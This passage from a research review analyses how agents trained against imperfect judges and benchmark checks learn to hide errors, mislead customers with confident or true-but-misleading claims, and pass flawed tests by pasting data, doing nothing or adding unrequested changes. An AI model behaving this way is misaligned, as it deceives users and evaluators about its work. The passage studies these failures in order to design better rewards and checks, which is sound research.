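The following numbers are an illustration, simpler than those in the paper. A failure that shows in the log is worth −1. A hidden failure is worth −2, because the user also loses the warning, and an untouched system is worth 0. If the log is silent, the judge gives a hidden failure probability p. Silence then scores

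p × (−2) + (1 − p) × 0 = −2p

while a visible failure scores −1, so hiding a failure beats showing it whenever p is below 0.5. In the paper, a visible failure costs 5 and hiding it costs a further r, which puts the threshold at 5 ÷ (5 + r). The more the judge minds hidden failures, the less suspicion it takes to deter them.

But more suspicion is not always better, because an agent that sensibly leaves the system alone also produces a silent log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 2 and always shows in the log, a failed one is worth −1, and the chance of success is only 20%. Trying openly is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4 on average, so the agent should leave the system alone.

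| What the agent does | True return | Score if p = 0.2 | Score if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves CUDA alone | 0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Tries, with errors visible | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | −1.2 | 0.08 | −0.56 |

A trusting judge (p = 0.2) gives the highest score to the worst policy. A suspicious judge (p = 0.6) gives it to an agent that openly makes a bad bet, because doing nothing would look like a cover-up. Leaving CUDA alone doesn't score highest at any value of p. It always ends in silence, while an attempt with hidden errors ends in either the same silence or a visible success, so the attempt always scores better.

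To describe these failures in general, Lang and colleagues define two errors for each attempt:

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

With p = 0.2, the judge overestimates a hidden failure by 1.6 and underestimates an untouched system by 0.4. Relative to a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and J_obs are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower, so the judge is better informed, but its true return J is also lower. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Trying openly under the suspicious judge is overjustification, and hiding errors under the trusting judge meets both definitions.

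Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for J_obs but not for J, it must show at least one of the two relative to a truly optimal policy with a lower J_obs. For any attempt, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, so for any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J. The policy that is optimal for J_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal one, so J_obs − J is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

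The theorem has several assumptions:

- The same events always produce the same observation.
- The judge's choices follow the formula exactly, and there are enough of them to recover G_obs.
- Training finds the best policy for the learned reward.
- The judge's belief after a given observation stays the same while the agent changes.

The model also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment. Lang and colleagues leave an agent's direct claims out of the analysis, such as telling a user that their investments are growing when they are not. This omission matters for language agents because their closing messages strongly influence judges, although one could treat a message as part of the state.

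The result classifies what goes wrong but does not predict how often or how badly. In simulations with an artificial judge that followed the formula, the agent began hiding errors exactly at the predicted threshold. This confirms the algebra but is little evidence about people. Advani's tests of AI judges are better evidence that the incentive is real, because training against a judge that prefers confident claims to admitted failures would reward the confident claims, although Advani did not train any agents that way.

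Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, apply the argument to language-model agents in a form that needs no model of the judge's belief. They define a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J. If a truly worse policy gets the best score, then

(its error) − (best policy's error) ≥ (best policy's true return) − (its true return)

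In the illustration with the trusting judge, the evaluation error is 1.28 for hiding errors and −0.4 for leaving CUDA alone. The difference, 1.68, exceeds the true loss of 1.2. The inequality holds for any score computed from part of an attempt, including a success check. It also means the size of a scorer's errors matters less than whether they favour some policies over others, so a judge that overrates every attempt by the same amount does no harm.

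### Correcting for what the judge could not see

An obvious remedy is to design the learning algorithm to account for what the evaluators cannot see. Lang and Forré use the example of the simulated robot that placed its hand between the camera and the object. If the algorithm were given the evaluators' belief that the robot had grasped the object, it could attribute their approval to grasping and not to the camera trick.

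Lang and colleagues ask how much this could achieve if the algorithm knew O and B exactly and had unlimited comparisons. It would know the judge's expected return for every observation, up to a constant, and would have to infer G from those values. Some changes to G average out to zero under the judge's belief for every observation, so they don't affect the judge's choices. They call the set of such changes the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ. It consists of the return functions that the belief matrix B maps to zero and that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. The comparisons determine G up to a constant only if this set contains only zero.

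In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent's command would have discarded errors. Suppose the judge considers the two commands equally likely after seeing a success, and values success at 2 either way. The judge's choices depend only on the average of the two values. A return function that gives 12 to success with the error-hiding command and −8 to success with the ordinary one therefore fits those choices as well as one that gives 2 to both, but an agent trained on it would always hide errors. More comparisons of the same kind can't rule out this return function.

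In another example, the ambiguity disappears. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long log that the judge dislikes reading. Comparisons between attempts that the judge can tell apart determine the value of stopping after Python. The value of a silent success can then be calculated from the average value of stopping after Python and succeeding silently.

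In four simulated settings, the standard method never learned the truly optimal policy, while a method that knew the judge's belief learned it in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ambiguity also allowed a worse outcome. They also prove that small mistakes about B cause only small mistakes about G if there is no ambiguity to begin with.

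But nobody can write down a real person's beliefs about every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré therefore model beliefs about a limited number of features. In their version, the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs across all observations linearly span every combination of features the environment can produce. They suggest building such a belief model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but leave testing it to later work.

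In some cases, the judge can't solve the problem by answering comparisons differently, because no set of answers leads to the best action. Suppose two results look identical but one is better, and aiming for the better one carries a small risk of a third result that looks different. The reward model has to give the two identical-looking results the same value. If that value is higher than the third result's, training favors aiming for the worse of the two, because doing so carries no such risk. If it is lower, training favors aiming for the third result.

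### A judge who knows the policy

Partial observation does no damage on average if the judge knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment responds, and updates beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J. A judge who knows that the agent always tries to install CUDA and always hides errors will read silence as failure, so p is 1 and a hidden failure scores its true −2. Under other policies, the judge may still misjudge single attempts, but the errors cancel out.

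Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, since a judge with that much knowledge could estimate the policy's value without observing anything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) weakens the requirement somewhat. If the agent's policy changes over time, the judge can form calibrated beliefs by knowing the initial policy, the rule by which it changes and the dynamics of the environment. Beliefs are calibrated when events the judge gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Well-calibrated probabilities over the possible policies are also enough. If the judge's beliefs are calibrated, an agent that obstructs the judge's view makes the judge less certain but not systematically wrong.

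A trained reward model is far from this ideal because it reflects the beliefs raters had when they made their comparisons, while training keeps changing the agent. Reflection AI collects new ratings every two weeks, which shortens the delay, but raters still have to guess from the answers what the current agent tends to do.

Emmons and colleagues also found that, in their model, an assistant that fully shares the user's goals sometimes does best by obstructing the user's view. For example, it may withhold details from someone who makes more mistakes when given complete information. Missing information alone therefore doesn't prove that the reward is bad.

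### Correct scores and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct scores throughout training do not guarantee an honest agent. Suppose agents are trained to answer questions about facts the developers cannot observe, such as whether the sun was shining, when the developers' weather report gives only temperature, rainfall and wind speed. One agent might report its own best estimate, while another might report whatever the evaluator would accept as true. If the evaluator is always right in training, both agents give the same answers and get the same rewards. Their answers differ only later, when the evaluator would be wrong.

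The theorem applies to any training method that depends only on behaviour and does not favour any one of the agents that perform optimally under every change in conditions. Such a method may produce the agent that imitates the evaluator, but how likely this is remains open. The theorem does not cover methods that examine the model's internals or otherwise favour honest agents. Under the theorem, a perfect training record is not enough to tell whether a refund agent has learned to report what happened or to report what its judge would believe.

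### Attributes that the reward omits

A reward can also leave out things that are easy to observe. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, and more of a rewarded attribute always raises the reward. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, and each has a minimum value. The agent maximizes its reward, and the reward function never changes.

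If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could increase its reward by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resource on a rewarded one, so the state would not be final.

This need not be bad overall, because the gains in the rewarded attributes might be worth more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also prove when the person ends up worse off than any level one cares to name. This happens, for every incomplete reward of this kind, under two conditions:

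- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Technically, the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set. Diminishing benefits from each attribute, along with steady or rising costs, are typically enough.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If its minimum is mild, so is the damage.

If the compactness condition fails, some incomplete rewards do not have this effect.

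The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. To illustrate, suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. The best possible state has all four at 5, a total of 20. Optimizing a reward that counts only revenue and engagement leads to about 7.1 for each of those and 0 for the other two, a total of 14.1. The person may gain at first, as resources move to attributes that had too few, but then loses more than they gained. In the paper's version, rewarding any two attributes eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start.

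An agent also has a limited number of turns and amount of text to divide among the parts of its task. Rereading a policy, checking whether a refund went through or asking a second passenger for consent uses some of that allowance. If the score doesn't reflect any of this work, training shifts the agent's turns and text to other work.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work in their model. The agent can hold all omitted attributes constant, or the person can keep updating the reward to include the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. Updating works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough and wastes nothing. It also requires the person to see the actual state of the world before each update, which a judge with only a transcript cannot do.

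### Indifference and pressure

The omitted-attribute theorem depends on competition for the shared resource, and without that competition an omission has much weaker consequences. A reward is *indifferent* to something if changing it affects neither the score nor the agent's chances of scoring well. A reward puts *pressure* on something if reducing it lets the agent score higher. AppWorld's duplicate payment request is a case of indifference, while a length penalty puts pressure on asking the brother whether he still wants to fly.

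A reward that is unaffected by an attribute does not protect it. In the worst case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, the agent destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one, and the person can do no better than switch it off at once. They then assume an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only if this frees something that the reward can use, and show that such an agent can produce real gains for a while. Real agents probably lie in between. The direction of their conduct is predictable where the reward creates pressure, but elsewhere it depends on earlier training and on chance, and can drift either way.

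Pressure can arise even when care and the task don't compete for a resource. In the CUDA example, an error message takes nothing away from the installation, but removing it raises the score because the judge is too generous to transcripts that show no errors. Looking for pressure in a reward therefore means checking both whether care uses up something the agent could use to score and whether damage, or hiding it, makes the attempt look better. Whether there is pressure also affects what it takes to fix the problem. When something doesn't affect the reward, an instruction or a habit from earlier training may be enough to protect it, since nothing works against it. Under pressure, that instruction or habit has to outweigh a gain that training keeps reinforcing.

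Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom to AI agents. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, but the score covers only some of them. The agent responds partly to the score and partly to the designer's real aims, to the extent it has absorbed them. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative influence of the score, and a quality the score omits keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight. Suppose, for example, that two qualities matter equally, the score covers one of them at its proper weight, λ is 0.8, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The agent then puts 96% of its effort into the scored quality, although an even split would be best.

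Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools, because every pair of tools that interact adds a quality to check, while evaluation budgets grow more slowly. This argument is less convincing, because their count treats all these qualities alike, although many may hardly matter. A single comparison of the whole database, as in tau-bench, can also catch faults from many combinations of tools at once. Their claim that a single overall score can control only one dimension of quality conflicts with their own model, in which an agent rewarded with a single number equal to the designer's true objective would divide its effort correctly. They report no experiment but propose one that would give the same model more tools and measure the qualities that the score leaves out.

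Training can also improve a quality that isn't scored if the same effort improves one that is. For example, an agent that learns to read the airline's policy carefully to produce the right database may also treat customers more fairly.

How far one can rely on such luck depends partly on how many policies are open to the agent. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their results. If the agent can vary its policy continuously in every direction, two rewards that each distinguish between policies are unhackable only if they are equivalent. If the set of policies is finite, an imperfect but unhackable reward exists under mild conditions. The first result shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find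 it.

The effect of training also depends on how strongly it selects for the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large scoring errors occur. If huge errors are more common than huge successes, the very highest scores will mostly be errors. This setting is simpler than agent training. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption in earlier work that the gap is independent of the goal. When very large values of both the gap and the goal are rare, dependence between them does not change the kind of effect. They also give an example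 in which very large gaps are more common and pushing the measure too far does harm.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that several researchers have therefore proposed limiting how hard an agent optimises. In the recommendation example, stopping at the right moment could leave the person with 20 instead of 14.1. But the reward keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop.

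## Feedback given after the consequences are known

A customer who rates an airline's agent at the end of a chat knows that the agent promised a refund but not whether it will arrive. The rating is therefore partly a prediction, and the customer bases much of that prediction on what the agent just said. The agent can raise its score by improving the outcome or by making it sound better than it will be.

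*RLHS* proposes a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the judge considers both the conversation and the simulated outcome before giving a score. The method tries to make the reward reflect some effects that the training environment would otherwise lack.

### Foresight and hindsight value

The argument uses three quantities:

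- s is the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the user has yet to discover, such as a television's real resolution.
- z is the user's state of mind at that point, which the agent has helped to shape.
- EU(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect if the world is in state s and the user acts on z.

The *foresight value* averages this benefit over the user's own belief b about the world:

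foresight value = sum over all s of b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

The *hindsight value* uses the belief w of a world model, here a language model that predicts outcomes:

hindsight value = sum over all s of w(s) × EU(s, z)

In both formulas, z affects the benefit through the user's choices, since a misled user makes worse ones. In the foresight value, z also affects how likely each state seems, so the agent's words can change the score without changing anything else. If the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, its belief w does not depend on those words, so w may be wrong but the agent cannot make it more wrong by talking. *RLHS* concludes that the simulated outcomes need not be accurate.

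Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only affordable one has a 30% chance of having it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the agent claims that the television has 8K, the customer is 95% sure of it and buys. If the agent admits that the listing doesn't include the resolution, the customer leaves.

| Agent's answer | True expected value | Score from the customer's prediction | Score if the world model says 45% | Score if the world model says 60% |
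|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It has 8K" | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| "The listing doesn't say" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A world model that estimates the chance at 45% is off by 15 percentage points but still gives the honest answer the higher score. If it estimates 60%, the false claim scores higher, because it leads to a purchase that the world model overrates. Independence stops the agent from inflating the estimate, but the agent can still raise its score by steering the user toward an existing error. So the claim that inaccuracy does no harm is too strong. The errors also have to be small enough, or random enough, not to favour bad advice.

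*RLHS* also proves a result about how far ahead the judge needs to see. Each later step counts for less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the judge sees N steps of consequences, leaving out the rest changes the measured difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most about 3.1 for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50. This limit shrinks quickly because of the discounting, under which a late harm counts for little by assumption, even if it matters a great deal to the person who suffers it.

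### Training advice chatbots

In the experiments, a chatbot advises users on what to buy in an online shop, where to eat or which online course to take. In each conversation, the user considers three options, each with a price and eight features. The user has to ask about the features, while the chatbot can read the full table, although some entries are marked as unspecified.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from Meta. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and chose an option or none. It then simulated the outcome and judged which of two chatbots had given the better service. For each task, this produced 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

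The measure of true utility came from the feature table, not from a model's opinion:

- Choosing nothing scores 0.
- Choosing an option that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Choosing a suitable option scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains a reward model on the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's score, while DPO adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons. With partial hindsight, the simulated user learns only part of the outcome, such as whether the purchased item meets the requirement, and with full hindsight the user learns all of it.

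| Feedback used in training | DPO: satisfaction | DPO: true utility | PPO: satisfaction | PPO: true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell until customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, both rose, though utility reached only 0.18, slightly better than buying nothing. Final satisfaction was much lower than with immediate feedback, as one would expect if the high ratings depended on false hopes.

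The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern. Training Llama-3-8B only on shopping conversations also changed its accuracy on the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a collection of trustworthiness tests. Its average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### Tests with people

*RLHS* then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement and asked a chatbot about three products by choosing from a fixed list of questions. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

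| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. This is the best evidence in the paper that the problem affects people as well as simulated users. It is still a mild test of consequences, because the study took about five minutes, participants didn't spend their own money on a television, and the outcome was only a message on the screen.

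A separate study tested whether the 70B model could stand in for human judges. In each of ten scenarios, a majority of the 30 people asked preferred the same shop as the model. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because a model that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in eighteen tries.

No other group seems to have published a replication. Work on a different task supports the diagnosis but not the remedy. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compared systems that recommend a series of interventions, and an AI judge ranked the system with the worst outcomes first. That system recommended too much, in long and confident prose. The result comes from one family of judges on one task, with outcomes the researchers defined themselves.

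### True statements that mislead

A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the chatbots trained on immediate feedback had learned. The researchers varied the information Llama-3-8B was given about the cheapest product. When the information showed that the product lacked the requested feature, the share of answers claiming the product had it rose from 12% to 68% after training. When the information did not cover the feature, the share rose from 21% to 85%. Confusion about the facts does not fully explain these increases, because the probabilities the model gave in separate multiple-choice questions changed much less than its claims to customers.

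In a statistical comparison of conversations, true but misleading statements were associated with more harm to the customer than false claims were. After training, such a statement was associated with a loss of 0.89 in the customer's utility, up from 0.49 before. An unsupported claim was associated with a loss of 0.53. These figures depend on an AI judge's labels, and human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

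Liang and colleagues did not repeat the tests on chatbots trained with hindsight. This matters because partial hindsight can fail to penalize a chatbot for leaving out relevant facts. *RLHS* gives an example in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. If the simulation shows only the outcome for the purchased item, the advice looks good and the customer never learns about the cheaper machine. To penalize the omission, the simulation would also have to show what the customer could have bought instead.

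### Simulated outcomes for agents that act

In these experiments, simulating the outcome is much like looking it up in a table. The first version of *RLHS* says the system gives the user "ground truth information about the outcome". When the 7B chatbot's own model replaced the 70B model as the simulator, PPO training still reached a utility of 0.12, which is encouraging evidence for weak simulators, but only on easy predictions.

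The simulated future also contains only one user and one decision, with no other customers, no shop staff who process returns and no family member who wanted a different television. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple query to a model may not be enough for processes with many stages. With the airline agent, asking a simulator whether the customer got her money would produce an answer only about the money. Her brother's lost seat would affect the reward only if someone had also thought to ask about other passengers.

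Agents with tools raise a further difficulty, because the formal argument assumes that the world changes only through the user's actions. A shopping chatbot gives advice and the user does the buying, so the simulator can predict what follows from the purchase without seeing the conversation. But an airline agent cancels the booking itself, so a simulator with no information about the agent's actions can't predict their consequences, while one given the whole transcript may treat the agent's account of them as fact. Giving the simulator only the tool calls and the final database would help, but these also contain text that the agent wrote. If the agent adds a note to the booking saying that both passengers agreed to cancel, the simulator may predict no complaint from the brother.

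Research on agents has used simulation for other purposes. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses language models to simulate the tools and the user and to assign rewards. The scoring instructions for one set of tasks cover whether the agent understood the request, followed the rules, formatted its tool calls properly and handled the replies correctly, but not what happened to anyone afterwards. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes simulating later consequences for users before they approve an agent's action, which could prevent harm but does not change the reward.

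The word "hindsight" is also common in agent training, usually with a narrower meaning. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), for example, the agent learns from what the environment returned after its actions, such as the output of its code. Such methods make better use of evidence already in the transcript but add no information about effects that occur after the transcript ends.

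### Waiting for real outcomes

Developers could avoid the simulator's errors by waiting to see what happens. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting users' judgements over time, because a rating given during the interaction can mislead when the consequences come later. Some researchers object to showing judges real outcomes, since this can reward an agent for succeeding by steps that nobody understands.

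Some forecasting agents are already trained on later events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search the web and estimate the probability of an event, such as a certain temperature in Dallas. In the evening, the system collects questions that should have answers the next day and stores each agent's searches and estimate. The next evening, it looks up the results, adds the rewards to the stored attempts and updates the model. It excludes questions whose results have not appeared or cannot be matched reliably. Three open models improved over successive rounds.

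*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) avoids waiting for outcomes by training on past events and hiding everything published after the forecast date. A model that gives an event probability p receives a reward of log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not, so reporting its actual estimate maximizes its expected reward. After training on 5,120 forecasting questions, Qwen3-32B's mean squared error on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A separate model determines what happened without seeing the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise to the reward but the forecaster cannot exploit them.

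This shortcut works because a forecast doesn't affect the event. An election has the same result whatever the model predicted, so one result can score any number of forecasts. But past records can't show how a customer would have responded to an email nobody sent, so an agent that acts has to wait for the consequences of what it did.

The delay can be long compared with the pace of training. Reflection AI spent four weeks training Beam. In that time, a training loop that waited for each batch of the fictional airline's refunds to arrive would complete only three or four updates. The developers could start new batches while waiting, but each reward would then apply to a version of the agent that was at least a week out of date.

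Late results are also noisy. Suppose that asking both passengers before cancelling reduces the share of customers who later dispute a charge from 6% to 5%. To detect this difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 8,000 customers for each version of the agent, because the average reward differs by only 0.01 while the standard deviation across customers is more than 0.2. Missing results can also bias the comparison if they are not missing at random. Excluding a late weather report does little harm, but excluding customers who gave up on their refund and stopped replying would remove some of the worst outcomes.

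Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLiveGym*, found that agents' scores varied widely even when the outside world stayed the same. They ran agents through weeks of recorded news, market prices and social media posts, with tasks such as warning of a price move before it happened. Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same model and setup accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or of the method for deciding when to act. Some of this variation came from habits that lasted through a run, such as repeatedly sleeping too long, so a poor final score could reflect one bad habit or many separate mistakes.

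Even a clear result has to be traced to the action that caused it. *AHEAD* (2026) describes this problem, called credit assignment, as a central difficulty in training agents. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026, all about language models. If the brother complains three weeks later, the cause may be the cancellation, the agent's failure to ask him, or a staff member's email that has nothing to do with the agent.

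In a sandbox, the developer can reduce this problem by comparing repeated attempts at the same cancellation. With a real customer, the agent gets only one attempt, so the developer never learns how other attempts would have turned out. Comparing that customer with others introduces differences in their trips, banks and families that the agent did not cause.

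## Success checks and the unrequested changes they accept

A sandbox, which the developer can reset and reuse, avoids most of these difficulties because a success check can inspect the result as soon as the agent stops. But most such checks have been written to test for the change the user requested.

### How developers build success checks

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe the checks of several widely used benchmarks. Most of them combine a few basic methods:

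- Unit tests run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, they are the tests that came with the human developers' own fix.
- State comparison runs a reference solution on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with what the agent left behind.
- Assertions test particular facts about the final state. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, runs each task's assertions inside the isolated computer the agent has been using.
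- Action matching searches the log for expected tool calls.
- Text matching searches the agent's messages for required information.

Action matching can fail an agent that reached the right result by another route, and text matching can pass an agent that merely included the right words. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent could pass 2% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks by pasting the whole database into its messages. They also examined CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. For one type of attack, its check searched the database log for a "sleep" command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues say that a check has outcome validity if a pass indicates that the agent completed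 the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed had flaws in outcome validity.

### Postconditions and frame conditions

A correct attempt makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was. In a program's specification, the first requirement is called the postcondition and the second is called the frame condition. For the airline customer's refund, the postcondition might be that her reservation is cancelled and that one refund of the right amount goes to her original card. The frame condition is that her other reservations, the vouchers and every other customer's bookings stay the same.

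The postcondition follows fairly directly from the request. The frame condition covers everything the request did not mention, so nobody can write it out item by item. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this difficulty, known as the frame problem, since the 1960s.

As a shortcut, Pysklo and colleagues compare the whole state and allow no other changes except those on a list. The list also has to cover harmless extras, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. Many tasks also have more than one correct result. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a state check accept every result a successful agent could reach and also cover state that is irrelevant to the task. The second recommendation makes the first harder to follow, because the more state a check covers, the more harmless variations its author has to foresee. The check will fail a correct attempt that includes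 a variation the author overlooked. Tau-bench avoids the problem by using only tasks with a single correct outcome, which is rarely an option for work taken from real life.

Some developers therefore check only whether the requested state was reached. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its own checks work this way. They pass an agent that reaches the requested state even if it also creates a second record.

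Judges that use written criteria have the same problem. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that a rubric cannot list in advance every way a task might go wrong, such as an agent adding an unrequested item to a shopping cart. Its system therefore reads each attempt a second time to look only for side effects. Side effects are hard for current judges to find. In AgentHorizon, a test Abrich cites, the judge best at finding them identified the mistake in only 24% of the 232 attempts labelled as having a bad side effect.

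A check can also forbid unrequested changes while requiring the agent to accomplish almost nothing. In tau-bench's airline tasks, when a customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Zhu and colleagues found that such requests made up 38% of these tasks, so an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38%, more than an agent using GPT-4o (35%). Zhang and colleagues still found 23 airline tasks in tau2-bench that give full marks to an agent that does nothing.

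### Testing a check with edited solutions

Abrich tested whether the checks in two benchmarks enforce the frame condition. The method comes from mutation testing, in which software engineers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Here the check takes the place of the tests, and a correct solution takes the place of the program:

1. Run the benchmark's reference solution and confirm that it passes.
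2. Edit the solution by hand to leave out some of the work, write a wrong value or add an unrequested change.
3. Run the edited solution from a fresh start, using only the actions available to an agent.
4. Inspect the resulting data separately, to confirm that the edit had the intended wrong effect.
5. Run the benchmark's own check, unmodified. A pass counts as a false positive only if step 4 confirmed the wrong effect.

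Step 4 matters because a repeated action often changes nothing. Liking a song twice, for example, leaves one like. When Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks, 39 of the attempts passed the tests, but in 33 of those the repeat did not increase the number of database changes.

The other six were real duplicates. Three came from variants of the dinner task described earlier. In the main example, three coworkers still owe their share, and the reference solution sends three requests. The edited solution repeats the last one, so one coworker gets a second, identical request and another notification. All four of the task's tests still pass. The duplicate changes the expected tables and doesn't alter older requests. The tests store the new requests in a dictionary with one entry per recipient, then compare the entries with the shares owed. The duplicate goes into the same entry as the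 original, so the four requests become three entries, all with the right amounts.

No test counts the requests. The evidence was in the database the tests read, but the dictionary discarded it.

The other three false positives came from a music queue task. Its tests compare sets of songs, so they don't detect a song added twice. Abrich tested 16 task templates with three variants each. The repeated write added data in five templates, and the tests rejected it in three of those.

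Adding one assertion to each template fixed both. The dinner assertion requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money. The queue assertion requires the number of songs to grow by exactly the number requested. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct solutions. They also passed 13 earlier attempts by real agents that the original tests had passed. In one of these, the agent had also started playing music without being asked. The repaired tests still accept that because they only add a rule against duplicates.

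The second benchmark, WorkArena, has agents fill in ServiceNow forms in a web browser. Its check compares the saved values of the requested fields and relies on a script in the web page to set a flag if any other field changes. If the flag is set, the check gives no reward. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. Abrich scheduled 84 comparisons between a correct solution and one that also filled in an extra field. The check was called once, after submission, and passed the solution with the extra field in all 36 comparisons that finished. The other 48 gave no result, mostly because of a problem with serial numbers on one form.

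Running the check after every field helped only partly. It caught all 12 attempts that filled the extra field first and all 4 that filled a drop-down menu last, but it still gave full reward to all 8 that filled a text or reference field last. This is probably because the browser reports a change to such a field only when the user leaves it, and in these attempts the user left it by clicking "submit". A repaired version that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited solutions in its test and accepted all 12 correct ones.

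| Planted error | Benchmark | Attempts | Rejected | Passed, no confirmed error | Passed, confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

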